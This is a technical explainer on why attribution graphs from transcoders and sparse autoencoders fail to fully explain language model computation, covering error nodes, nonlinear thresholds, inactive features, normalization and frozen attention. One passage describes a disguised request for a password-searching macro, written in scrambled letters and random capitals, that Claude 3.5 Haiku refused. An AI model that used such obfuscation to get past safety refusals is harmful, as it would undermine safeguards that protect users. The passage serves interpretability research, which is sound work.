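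Ameisen and colleagues attribute their error nodes partly to dictionaries that are too small. Results from Engels and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries would reduce this error, but only up to a point. The claim that the nonlinear error stays constant at still larger sizes is an extrapolation. Transcoders may also behave differently from SAEs, because their errors also include failures to imitate the MLP's computation.

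The nonlinear error also matters for the model's predictions. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful search reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Error nodes in a graph have no incoming edges. Engels and colleagues tested whether earlier features could account for some of this error by trying to predict the error at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each reconstruction predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error. Researchers could therefore trace a small part of an error node back to earlier features, but most of it would remain unexplained.

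Error nodes matter more for some prompts than for others. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes. In the joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that in many cases these nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

In an extreme example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful. Poor reconstruction is expected here because scrambled text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. Average scores on ordinary text therefore don't reliably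 indicate how well a graph will explain the model's response to a disguised attack.

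## Why do the connections alone not determine the output?

Even if a transcoder reconstructed every MLP output perfectly, so that a graph had no error nodes and every edge had the right weight, the graph would not determine what the network does on other inputs. The edges into a feature account for its score, but they do not show how the network turns that score into a strength or when an edge would change.

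### The argument from linearity

The basic argument has four steps:

1. A chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step.
2. In a linear step, changing one input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are.
3. Language models compute conditions that break this rule, such as "both of these features are present".
4. The nonlinear operations therefore do part of the work, and a description that leaves them out does not determine the output.

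The first two steps are mathematics. If one layer multiplies a vector x by the matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, the two together multiply x by the single matrix W₂W₁. Offsets only add a constant. However many layers a graph has, its output for two features a and b would then have the form

output = pa + qb + c

where p, q and c are fixed numbers. Switching b on adds q whether or not a is on. If each feature is either off (0) or on (1), it follows that

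output(1, 1) + output(0, 0) = output(1, 0) + output(0, 1)

because both sides equal p + q + 2c. An output that is 1 only when both features are on would need 1 + 0 = 0 + 0. An output that is 1 when exactly one of them is on, the condition known as exclusive-or, would need 0 + 0 = 1 + 1. No choice of connections satisfies either equation.

The third step is a claim about real networks, and how much it matters depends on how often such conditions arise. If a network's nonlinear operations hardly ever changed one feature's effect on another, its connections would nearly determine its output.

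### The same connections, two conditions

Suppose a and b each connect to a target feature with weight 1. The target sums a, b and an offset, then applies a ReLU. The table compares targets with offsets of 0 and −1.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The target without an offset is active if either feature a or feature b is on, while the target with an offset is active only if both are. The two targets have identical connections, so on a prompt where a and b are both on, an attribution graph would show two edges of +1 into each target.

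In the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, every feature has an offset of this kind. The CLT features of Ameisen and colleagues instead have a JumpReLU threshold, which has the same effect. For example, if a feature has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both with a weight of 1, a threshold of 0.5 makes it activate when either input is 1, while a threshold of 1.5 makes it activate only when both are.

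The formula for "both" comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), in which Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied how few neurons a network needs to compute such conditions. Giving each pair of m features its own neuron would take about m²/2 neurons, but they proved that far fewer are enough if only a few features are on at a time. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two of them are on. The average of all the neurons that read from both a and b is a good estimate of whether both are on. The results concern idealized on-off features and do not establish how often language models do this, but they show that a layer could compute many such conditions without devoting a neuron to any one of them.

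### An edge that changes sign

If an MLP lies between the features, the edge itself can change. Suppose a and b reach the target through two neurons:

output = ReLU(a + b) − 2.5 × ReLU(a + b − 1.2)

| a | b | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

This network computes exclusive-or. When only a is on, the second neuron is off, because 1 − 1.2 is negative. A small change in either feature then affects the output only through the first neuron, so the rate of change is +1 for both. Switching b on as well lowers the output from 1 to 0, whereas treating these rates as fixed connections would give an output of 2.

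When both features are on, both neurons are on, and the rate for each feature is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The edge from b is therefore negative on this input and positive on another, although the network's weights are the same. At this rate, switching b off would raise the output from 0 to 1.5, but it rises only to 1.

Each set of rates gives the exact output for its own input. When only a is on, the output is a + b = 1. When both are on, it is 3 − 1.5a − 1.5b = 0. So a linear formula can match the network perfectly on one prompt without describing the function the network computes.

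Averaging effects over inputs doesn't solve the problem. Switching b on raises the output by 1 if a is off and lowers it by 1 if a is on, so the average effect is zero. A graph of average effects would have no edge from b, even though changing b always changes the output. Integrated gradients give the correct effect of −1 for switching b on while a is on, but that number is wrong when a is off.

### How common are such conditions in real networks?

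Farnik and colleagues' tests of Jacobian SAEs might suggest that such cases are rare. Most of the relations they sampled between features on either side of an MLP sublayer were straight lines, and the rate of change nearly always predicted the effect of a large change. The share of straight lines was noticeably lower for ordinary SAEs, so part of this result comes from how Jacobian SAEs are trained.

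The test also varied one feature at a time, so it cannot detect when an output requires two features to be active together. For example, as a rises from 0 to 1, the graph of ReLU(a + b − 1) is a straight line whether b is on or off, but its slope is 1 when b is on and 0 when b is off.

To detect such conditions, researchers need to intervene from two starting points. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which inputs can combine at a node:

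| Type | Both inputs on, one switched off | Both inputs off, one switched on |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Some effect | Some effect |

Most methods for finding circuits use only the first kind of intervention, so they can miss OR connections. Chen and colleagues show that methods based on derivatives do worst, because they miss these connections entirely. A search that switches components off one at a time usually finds one of the inputs to an OR, because once the others are off, switching off the last one changes the output. Which input it finds depends on the order in which the components are switched off.

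They applied both kinds of intervention to GPT-2 small, with attention heads and MLP sublayers as the nodes. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After sorting the connections into the three types, they removed one or two connections into the same node and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

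This is evidence that components of a real model combine in ways that a list of connections does not show. The inputs to an OR mostly had the same function, so they may be backups for each other, while an AND usually joined components with different functions. But the ADDER connections contributed far more to the output than the other two types, so a purely additive account may still capture much of what the model does on this task. The experiment also doesn't reliably show how common each type is, because one search method found nearly equal numbers of all three and another found many more ADDER connections. The experiment did not test SAE or transcoder features.

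### Do features describe the mechanism?

Sharkey and colleagues object more generally that SAEs describe what enters and leaves a mechanism but not the mechanism itself. They argue that a network's mechanisms consist of its weights, its nonlinear operations and other parts of its architecture. Working out what happens between the inputs and outputs requires further analysis, which can take a lot of time and resources and can depend on the choice of data. In the exclusive-or example, an SAE could identify a, b and the output perfectly without revealing either neuron or the offset of −1.2.

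The September 2025 version of the paper cites the work on CLTs but keeps the objection and applies it to transcoders, among other methods.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, add that the features may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose a network's inputs are red or blue squares and circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with one feature for each color and each shape needs two active features per input. An SAE with one feature for each combination, such as "red square", needs only one, so training for sparsity favors it. This SAE's activation rule then computes "red and square", which the network never computes. A graph of these features would contain a nonlinear step that comes from the SAE rather than the network.

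Chughtai and Bushnaq consider transcoders a step in the right direction because transcoders use activity from more than one place in the network. Both researchers doubt that current versions solve the problem, but they present their argument as a serious concern, not proof that the approach must fail.

### What a complete specification settles

Defenders of transcoders can reply that a replacement model is more than a set of directions. It has encoder and decoder vectors, offsets or thresholds, and an activation rule, and it takes its attention and normalization from the original network. Together, these parts determine its output on every prompt.

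The reply works for the exclusive-or example. A transcoder could learn two features, P = ReLU(a + b) and Q = ReLU(a + b − 1.2). The edges from a and b to P and Q would all be 1, the edge from P to the output would be 1, and the edge from Q to the output would be −2.5. These weights are the same on every input, so no edge changes sign. Q switches on only when a and b are both on, and anyone who knows its offset and activation rule can work this out.

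This answers the objection for the replacement model, but the original network may work differently. Suppose a and b never occurred together in the text used to train the transcoder. A transcoder with only feature P would then have no reconstruction error on that text, but it would give 2 instead of 0 the first time both were on. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT that perfectly reconstructed the training data might not have learned the same function as the original network.

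The reply also doesn't apply to the graphs that researchers draw, which contain only part of the specification. On a prompt where only a is on, Q is inactive, so the graph shows a path from a through P to the output but doesn't show that switching b on would activate Q and cancel the effect. To predict this, a reader would need the offsets and the inactive features as well as the edges.

A complete specification of a model may not explain it. The original network's weights and architecture specify its output completely, but researchers draw graphs because nobody can understand a model by reading its weights. A replacement model is easier to understand because people can label many of its features. But it may have millions of features, so any readable account has to leave out most of the specification.

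### Why a feature for a sum needs two steps

Addition shows how much of a real computation can depend on thresholds. The argument about a feature for "the sum is 5" can be stated for any four numbers x, y, z and w. If h is the score of a feature that reads both numbers of a problem directly, then

h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)

because both sides contain the same contributions. If both scores on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It rules out a feature that responds to every pair of numbers with a given sum and to no others.

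Exclusive-or is the smallest example of a function that a single threshold cannot compute. A feature with one threshold can detect when a and b are both on, but not when exactly one of them is. If it is active when only a is on and when only b is on, it must also be active when both are on or when neither is.

The derivation assumes that all four pairs have the same threshold and normalization divisor. ReLU and JumpReLU features have fixed thresholds, but TopK features do not, so the constraint may not hold for them.

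The lookup table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku provide the missing step. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" needs only one threshold to check that both numbers are present. Ten such pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and a later feature can add up the ten lookup features. In the CLT's prompt-independent weights, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

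In a simplified version, each lookup feature gets 1 point if the first number has the right last digit and 1 point if the second does. Its threshold is 1.5, so it activates only when both digits are right.

| Problem | Score of the 6 + 9 feature | Score of the 7 + 8 feature | Total of all ten scores | Total after thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 + 58 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

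With the thresholds, the later feature receives input only when the sum ends in 5. Without them, its input would be 2 on every addition problem, because each number's last digit matches exactly one of the ten pairs. All the connections would still be in place, but they would carry no information about the sum.

A lookup feature is easy to mistake for a sum feature. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought, from examples of text alone, that a feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. In arithmetic, they could check such labels by plotting a feature's strength on all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. Few other tasks let researchers check completely when a feature is active.

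### Features that matter because they are off

An inactive feature has a strength of 0, so all its outgoing edges in an attribution graph are 0 and the graph leaves it out. But sometimes the model gives its answer because another feature switched the inactive one off.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model. The output was an apology stating that it could find no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant had positive edges to this group, so the group appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group's activity further.

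When the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for known names and known answers had turned off or weakened the "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph of this answer can show how the Jordan features promote "basketball", but if the "can't answer" features are off, it cannot show why the model answered instead of declining.

In an invented example, a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 0 receives +2 by default and −3 from the features for a known name. Its score is −1, so it is off and does not appear in the graph. If the name is unfamiliar, the feature does not receive the −3, so its score is 2 and it turns on.

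Interventions partly confirmed the account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. The successful interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

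The same suppression may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognized the name, and they had negative edges to the "can't answer" features. Suppressing these "known answer" features strongly enough made the model refuse instead.

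Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but it is hard to find among tens of millions of others. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin, and looked for features that were active on at least one of them. This works only if someone can think of a suitable second prompt. They also suggested removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active, but had not yet tried it.

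Prompt-independent weights don't solve the problem either. Many of the largest virtual weights join features that are never active together, so they never affect the model in practice. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

weighted connection from i to j = V × (average of fᵢ × fⱼ) / (average of fⱼ)

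If feature i always switches feature j off, fᵢ × fⱼ is 0 on every token, so the weighted connection is also 0. The filter removes meaningless connections, but also the ones that suppress a feature most completely.

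## How wrong are predictions when activation rules and normalization are held fixed?

Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 1.5 and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, and one source has an edge of +1.0 to it. Removing the source lowers the pre-activation to 0.5, so the feature switches off and its strength falls by 1.5, not by the 1.0 predicted from the edge. With a ReLU, its strength would have fallen by 1.0.

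Holding normalization fixed causes a different error, because removing a source also changes the number the network divides everything else by. The removal can therefore affect features that the source has no edge to.

### Which features switch on or off

Li measured the error from holding the activation rule fixed, using pairs of SAEs on neighboring layers of small Pythia models. Five public pairs use TopK and keep 16 or 32 of 32,768 features at each token position. Li also tested a public ReLU pair and trained eight more TopK pairs. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li multiplied the strength of each active feature in the earlier layer by 0.9, 0.5 or 0, then computed the actual changes in the next layer's features.

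Li calls the distance that a feature's score must move before the feature switches on or off its margin. In this invented example, the rule keeps the two largest scores, and an intervention in the earlier layer lowers the score of feature Q by 0.1:

| Feature | Score before | Margin | Score after | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.00 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
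| Q | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| R | 1.05 | −0.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

The usual prediction, which Li calls the standard graph, adds the predicted score changes only to features that were already active. In the example, it gives Q a strength of 1.00 and leaves R at 0. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to every score, including those of inactive features, and then applies the TopK rule again. It predicts all three features in the example correctly.

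Li divides the length of a prediction's error by the length of the true change in feature strengths. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. The standard graph scores 0.95 in the example because it predicts almost none of the change.

Switches like this are common. On the public TopK pairs, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and even reducing it by one tenth did so in 19% to 25%. Only a few of the thousands of features can be active at once, so there is usually an inactive one just below the cutoff.

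### Why the activation rule matters so much

The table gives median errors for three of the public pairs. The last two come from the same layers of the same model, a version of Pythia-70M trained on text without duplicates.

| SAE pair | Zeroed: standard | Zeroed: margin | Halved: standard | Halved: margin | Cut by a tenth: standard | Cut by a tenth: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M (main pair) | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
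| TopK, deduplicated | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.781 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, deduplicated | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph does well on the ReLU pair even though features switch on and off there too. Zeroing one feature moved the score of at least one other across zero in 69% of cases. These switches cause little error because a ReLU feature's strength changes gradually near zero. If its score falls from 0.02 to −0.03, it loses 0.02 of strength, and the standard graph is wrong by only 0.03. When a TopK feature switches off, it loses its whole strength, which is at least the cutoff, and the feature that replaces it gains about as much. In the TopK pairs, the typical switching feature's strength changed by 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

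When zeroing a feature changed the active set, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths on the public TopK pairs, but only 5% on the ReLU pair. The two kinds of SAE also differed in training duration and in the length of their training texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation rule. Still, the difference is in the direction expected from the mathematics.

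This is compatible with most connections in Jacobian SAEs being nearly linear. A prediction can be right for nearly every pair of features and still miss most of the total change if the few features that switch on or off change the most.

Li did not test JumpReLU, the activation rule used in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues. A JumpReLU feature also jumps at its threshold, but the threshold is fixed, so one feature switching on does not switch another off. The errors probably depend on how high the thresholds are and how many features are close to them.

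With TopK, the cutoff moves too. As a control, Li tracked the scores of all features but compared them with the old cutoff. For the three sizes of change combined, the error on the main pair was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. Predicting which features will switch on also requires both the margin and the expected change in score. When Li told each method how many features would switch on, choosing those closest to the cutoff found 43% of them, choosing those with the largest predicted increase found 3%, and combining the two found 85%.

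### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether predicting the features more accurately also predicts the model's answer more accurately. The test used the main pair and subject-verb agreement prompts such as "The teachers near the car". The output measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

For each intervention on a layer 3 feature, Li inserted the predicted feature strengths at layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the resulting change in the output measure with the true change. The table shows the average error in logits.

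| Strengths inserted at layer 4 | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus random extra features | 0.185 |
| Strengths from before the intervention (no change) | 0.237 |
| True strengths after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The margin graph and the true strengths both did worse than predicting no change, so the margin graph's errors in predicting the features cannot be the main problem.

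The cause is the reconstruction error ε. An activation vector x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and ε, and Li's test changed x̂ but kept ε at its value from before the intervention. In the example above, the reconstruction loses 1.10 of Q's direction and gains 1.05 of R's. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, x̂ moves by about 1.5. The actual x may have moved much less, in which case ε must have changed to cancel most of the movement in x̂. With ε held fixed, the computed x moves as far as x̂ does. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction that came from switching features typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as x.

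The model's later layers take x as input and do not depend on the SAE's cutoff. Some of the switching therefore comes from how the SAE describes the activation, and leaving it out helps the standard graph. The result comes from one task, one pair of SAEs, and the 4,893 interventions that changed the output measure by at least 0.034. The five methods ranked in the same order when Li included all 9,600 interventions.

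A local replacement model also lets features switch on or off while its error terms stay fixed. Its features replace MLP outputs rather than the whole residual stream, so Li's numbers do not apply to it, but the same kind of mistake is possible.

The reconstruction error also matters when a prediction passes through two transformer blocks. Li predicted how the features at layer 4 would change, converted that change back into an activation vector, and used it to predict the features at layer 5. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Even with the true feature strengths at layer 4, the error was 0.996, hardly better than predicting no change. When Li carried the change through both blocks as an activation vector and converted it to features only at layer 5, the error was 0.053. Joining edges from one SAE to the next can therefore produce large errors over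 longer paths, even if each edge is accurate.

### Errors that grow with the size of the change

Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the block between the two SAEs is linear along the intervention, apart from a constant. The graph's remaining error of 0.121 on the main pair must therefore come from the block's nonlinear operations, which are the MLP neurons, normalization and attention. Recomputing the attention weights lowered the error to 0.072.

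These operations are smooth or nearly so, and their errors follow a more regular pattern. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine where attribution patching goes wrong. For a single number a that changes by δ, the true effect on the output is

effect = (rate × δ) + ½ × (curvature × δ²) + smaller terms

Curvature is how fast the rate itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its main error grows with the square of the change. Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. A low score means the estimate is reliable. If the first term is 2.0 and the second is 0.3, the score is 0.15. Halving the change gives terms of 1.0 and 0.075, so the score also halves.

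Most of the curvature comes from the network after the component, not the component itself. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the output with respect to that neuron. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. So a researcher can't tell from a node alone whether its estimated effect on the output is reliable. Computing the second term takes one more backward pass. A version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

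The analysis assumes smooth operations, and Zhang and Wang leave the activation rules of SAEs to future work. This assumption matters because when a feature is just above a TopK cutoff or a JumpReLU threshold, its margin shows that it is close to switching off but its derivatives don't. The reliability score and the margin therefore detect different failures.

The margin graph's advantage shrinks when several features are removed at once, because that is a larger change. On Li's main pair, its median error was 0.347 for removing two features and 0.670 for removing all 16 active features, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Using integrated gradients with five points and then applying TopK again reduced the error for 16 features to 0.124.

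### Holding normalization fixed

Fixing the normalization divisor changes the predicted effect of removing something, even though, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, it does not change the result on the input being studied.

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4). The network divides it by its length, 5, and a logit equals the first entry of the result, 3/5 = 0.6. One attention head contributed all of the second entry. With the divisor fixed at 5, the predicted logit stays at 0.6 when that head is removed. In the actual network, removing the head changes the vector to (3, 0) and its length to 3, so the logit rises to 1.0.

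Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that comes from fixing the normalization divisor in GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the divisor fixed. To compute the true direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalized again. On 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. This measurement covers only the final normalization step, not effects that pass through later layers.

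They also removed normalization from GPT-2 by replacing the divisors with constants one at a time while training the model further. On filtered text, this raised the prediction loss by only 0.03 to 0.10 across the four GPT-2 sizes. In the resulting small model, the error in direct effects was zero, as it must be when everything between a head and the logits is linear. A model that was trained further but kept normalization had an error of 58%, so further training alone did not help.

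Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate in the models without normalization, which suggests that other nonlinear operations cause much of its error. This does not show that fixing the divisor is harmless, because attribution patching normally takes the derivative of normalization into account instead of fixing the divisor.

Normalization can also make a removed component look unimportant. According to *GIM* (2025), Rushing and Nanda showed that normalization can compensate for a removed layer by rescaling the remaining signals. An intervention in the full network includes this compensation, but a graph with fixed normalization divisors leaves it out.

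### How errors build up over several layers

Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same changes in it and in the original 18-layer model. At a single token position, they added a random direction to the residual stream, added a feature's encoder vector, or altered a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the third kind of change the most realistic. A random direction may be one that the network hardly uses, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

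In each model, they subtracted the activations of the unchanged run from those of the changed run at every later layer, then compared the resulting vectors between the two models. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these averages are consistent with the replacement model getting the size of the effect about right and its direction somewhat wrong.

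In later layers, the predicted direction became gradually less accurate, and the error in size became very large. Larger CLTs did worse on size and slightly worse on direction, although they reconstruct MLP outputs better. A lower reconstruction error on ordinary text therefore does not imply a better prediction of what happens after a change. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of CLTs. They predicted size more accurately one layer after the change, but errors built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders.

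Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization divisors cause the errors in size. If a change makes the residual stream vector 20% longer, the original network divides by 20% more before the next sublayer, which weakens the change's effect there. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so the change has its full effect, and this repeats at the next layer. This explanation is plausible but untested. Fixed error terms and features that wrongly switch on or off could also contribute. The researchers also froze attention in both models, so the comparison leaves out any error from changes in attention.

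### Which changes can a graph predict?

An attribution graph is most reliable for small changes and short distances. When Li reduced a feature by a tenth, the standard graph's median error one layer later was at most 0.02 on every pair. When a feature is removed completely, whether the numbers on the edges are usable depends on the activation rule. They were nearly right with ReLU, but with TopK a researcher has to apply the rule again even to predict which features will be active. Beyond the next layer, the graph predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

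The strong interventions common in published case studies lie outside this range. When Li multiplied a feature by four, the set of active features in the next layer changed in 95% to 99% of cases. Such an experiment can confirm that an effect has the expected direction, but the edge weights do not predict its size. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between influence in the graph and measured effects. This is consistent with the limitation, because the correlation compares rankings and would be the same if every predicted size were ten times too large.

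For a single layer, Li also tested a method for identifying reliable predictions. It accepts a prediction that a feature will be on or off only if the change is small enough and the feature's predicted margin exceeds an estimate of the possible error. None of the roughly 668 million predictions it accepted was wrong. It accepted at least 97% of predictions when Li reduced a feature by a tenth, but only 21% to 71% when Li removed the feature. The error estimate requires derivatives at the changed activation as well as the original one, so the method doesn't replace an experiment that takes little compute. Rerunning the block for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-center GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

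## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed?

Besides the normalization divisors, the local replacement model also holds the attention patterns fixed. This leaves out half of what an attention head does.

Researchers call the half that computes the attention pattern the QK circuit, for queries and keys, and the half that carries information between positions the OV circuit, for outputs and values. If x(d) is the vector at the current position and x(s) is the vector at a position it can attend to, then

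score(d, s) = x(d) · W_QK x(s)

weight(d, s) = exp(score(d, s)) / sum of exp(score(d, j)) over all available positions j

output at d = sum of weight(d, s) × W_OV x(s) over all available positions s

An attention head uses W_QK, which combines its query and key matrices, to compute its attention weights. It uses W_OV, which combines its value and output matrices, to compute what it copies from each position. Freezing the attention pattern turns the attention weights into constants, so an attribution graph shows how features affect the head's output through W_OV but omits how they affect the attention weights through W_QK.

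A graph made with attention patterns held fixed can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. It can also make a feature look unimportant if the feature mainly affects queries or keys. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word's main role is to shape the attention patterns.

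Freezing attention patterns is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, freezes them and the normalization divisors at their values for the prompt being studied, so the direct effects in its graphs are exact only for those values.

### Two graphs that miss the main step

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features on the earlier "Sally" have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph therefore traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word.

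The likely reason is induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, in this case the "Sally" after the first "Aunt". Earlier research had explained induction in small attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

The second failure involves a more complicated computation. The model had to choose the year World War II ended from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the letter B itself, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On further investigation, the researchers found three features active on correct options, and interventions showed that they were crucial to the answer.

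Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not the main step. They report many other cases in which holding attention patterns fixed made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Why an attention score needs pairs of features

An OV circuit with fixed weights is linear, so each feature contributes to its output separately. An attention score multiplies two vectors, one from each position, so its contributions come from pairs. Suppose the features at the query position have strengths fᵢ and those at the key position have strengths gⱼ. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out, the score is then

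score = sum over all pairs of fᵢ × gⱼ × mᵢⱼ, plus bias terms

The constant mᵢⱼ comes from the two features' decoder vectors and the head's query and key matrices. Any error in reconstructing the vectors from features adds further terms to the sum. Ge and colleagues used the same kind of sum to explain how GPT-2 small completes "WebM".

In this invented example, a head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", with two features on each side:

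| Query feature | Key feature: name of an aunt (strength 1.5) | Key feature: first name (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Current word is "Aunt" (strength 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| A name comes next (strength 1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

The four terms add up to a score of 3.7. Removing the "Aunt" feature lowers the score by 2.4, and removing the "name of an aunt" feature lowers it by 2.7. Removing both lowers it by only 2.7, because the two features share the largest term. No way of dividing the score among single features would predict all three results.

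The number of terms grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, so a single head has 2.1 million terms.

Even a full list of terms explains only the score. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3.7 and competes with one other token, which has a score of 1.7. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.88. If the other token's score rises to 3.7, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.5, although its own score hasn't changed. A query feature that adds the same amount to both scores has no effect on the weights.

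### Tracing attention to pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this kind of sum to the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ranked the terms by size so that a researcher can read the most important pairs first.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge, which the original graphs don't show because they add up all the routes between two features. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. To avoid this, they used SAE features of the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighboring layers. A head's share of an edge is then the product of the two features' strengths, a constant from the head's OV circuit, and the attention weight. But these edges pass through MLP neurons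 again, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for one prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their attention scores came partly from a general tendency to attend to names and partly from a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as an aunt's name.

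To test this, the researchers altered the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" only where they entered the QK circuits of the important heads, about 3–10% of all heads. With these features removed there, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". When the researchers froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads. They suspect later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. If so, experiments with frozen attention can overstate the effect of a change.

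For the multiple-choice question, the important heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice. This fills in the step missing from the original graph. In the step before it, the "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error nodes kept the researchers from tracing how.

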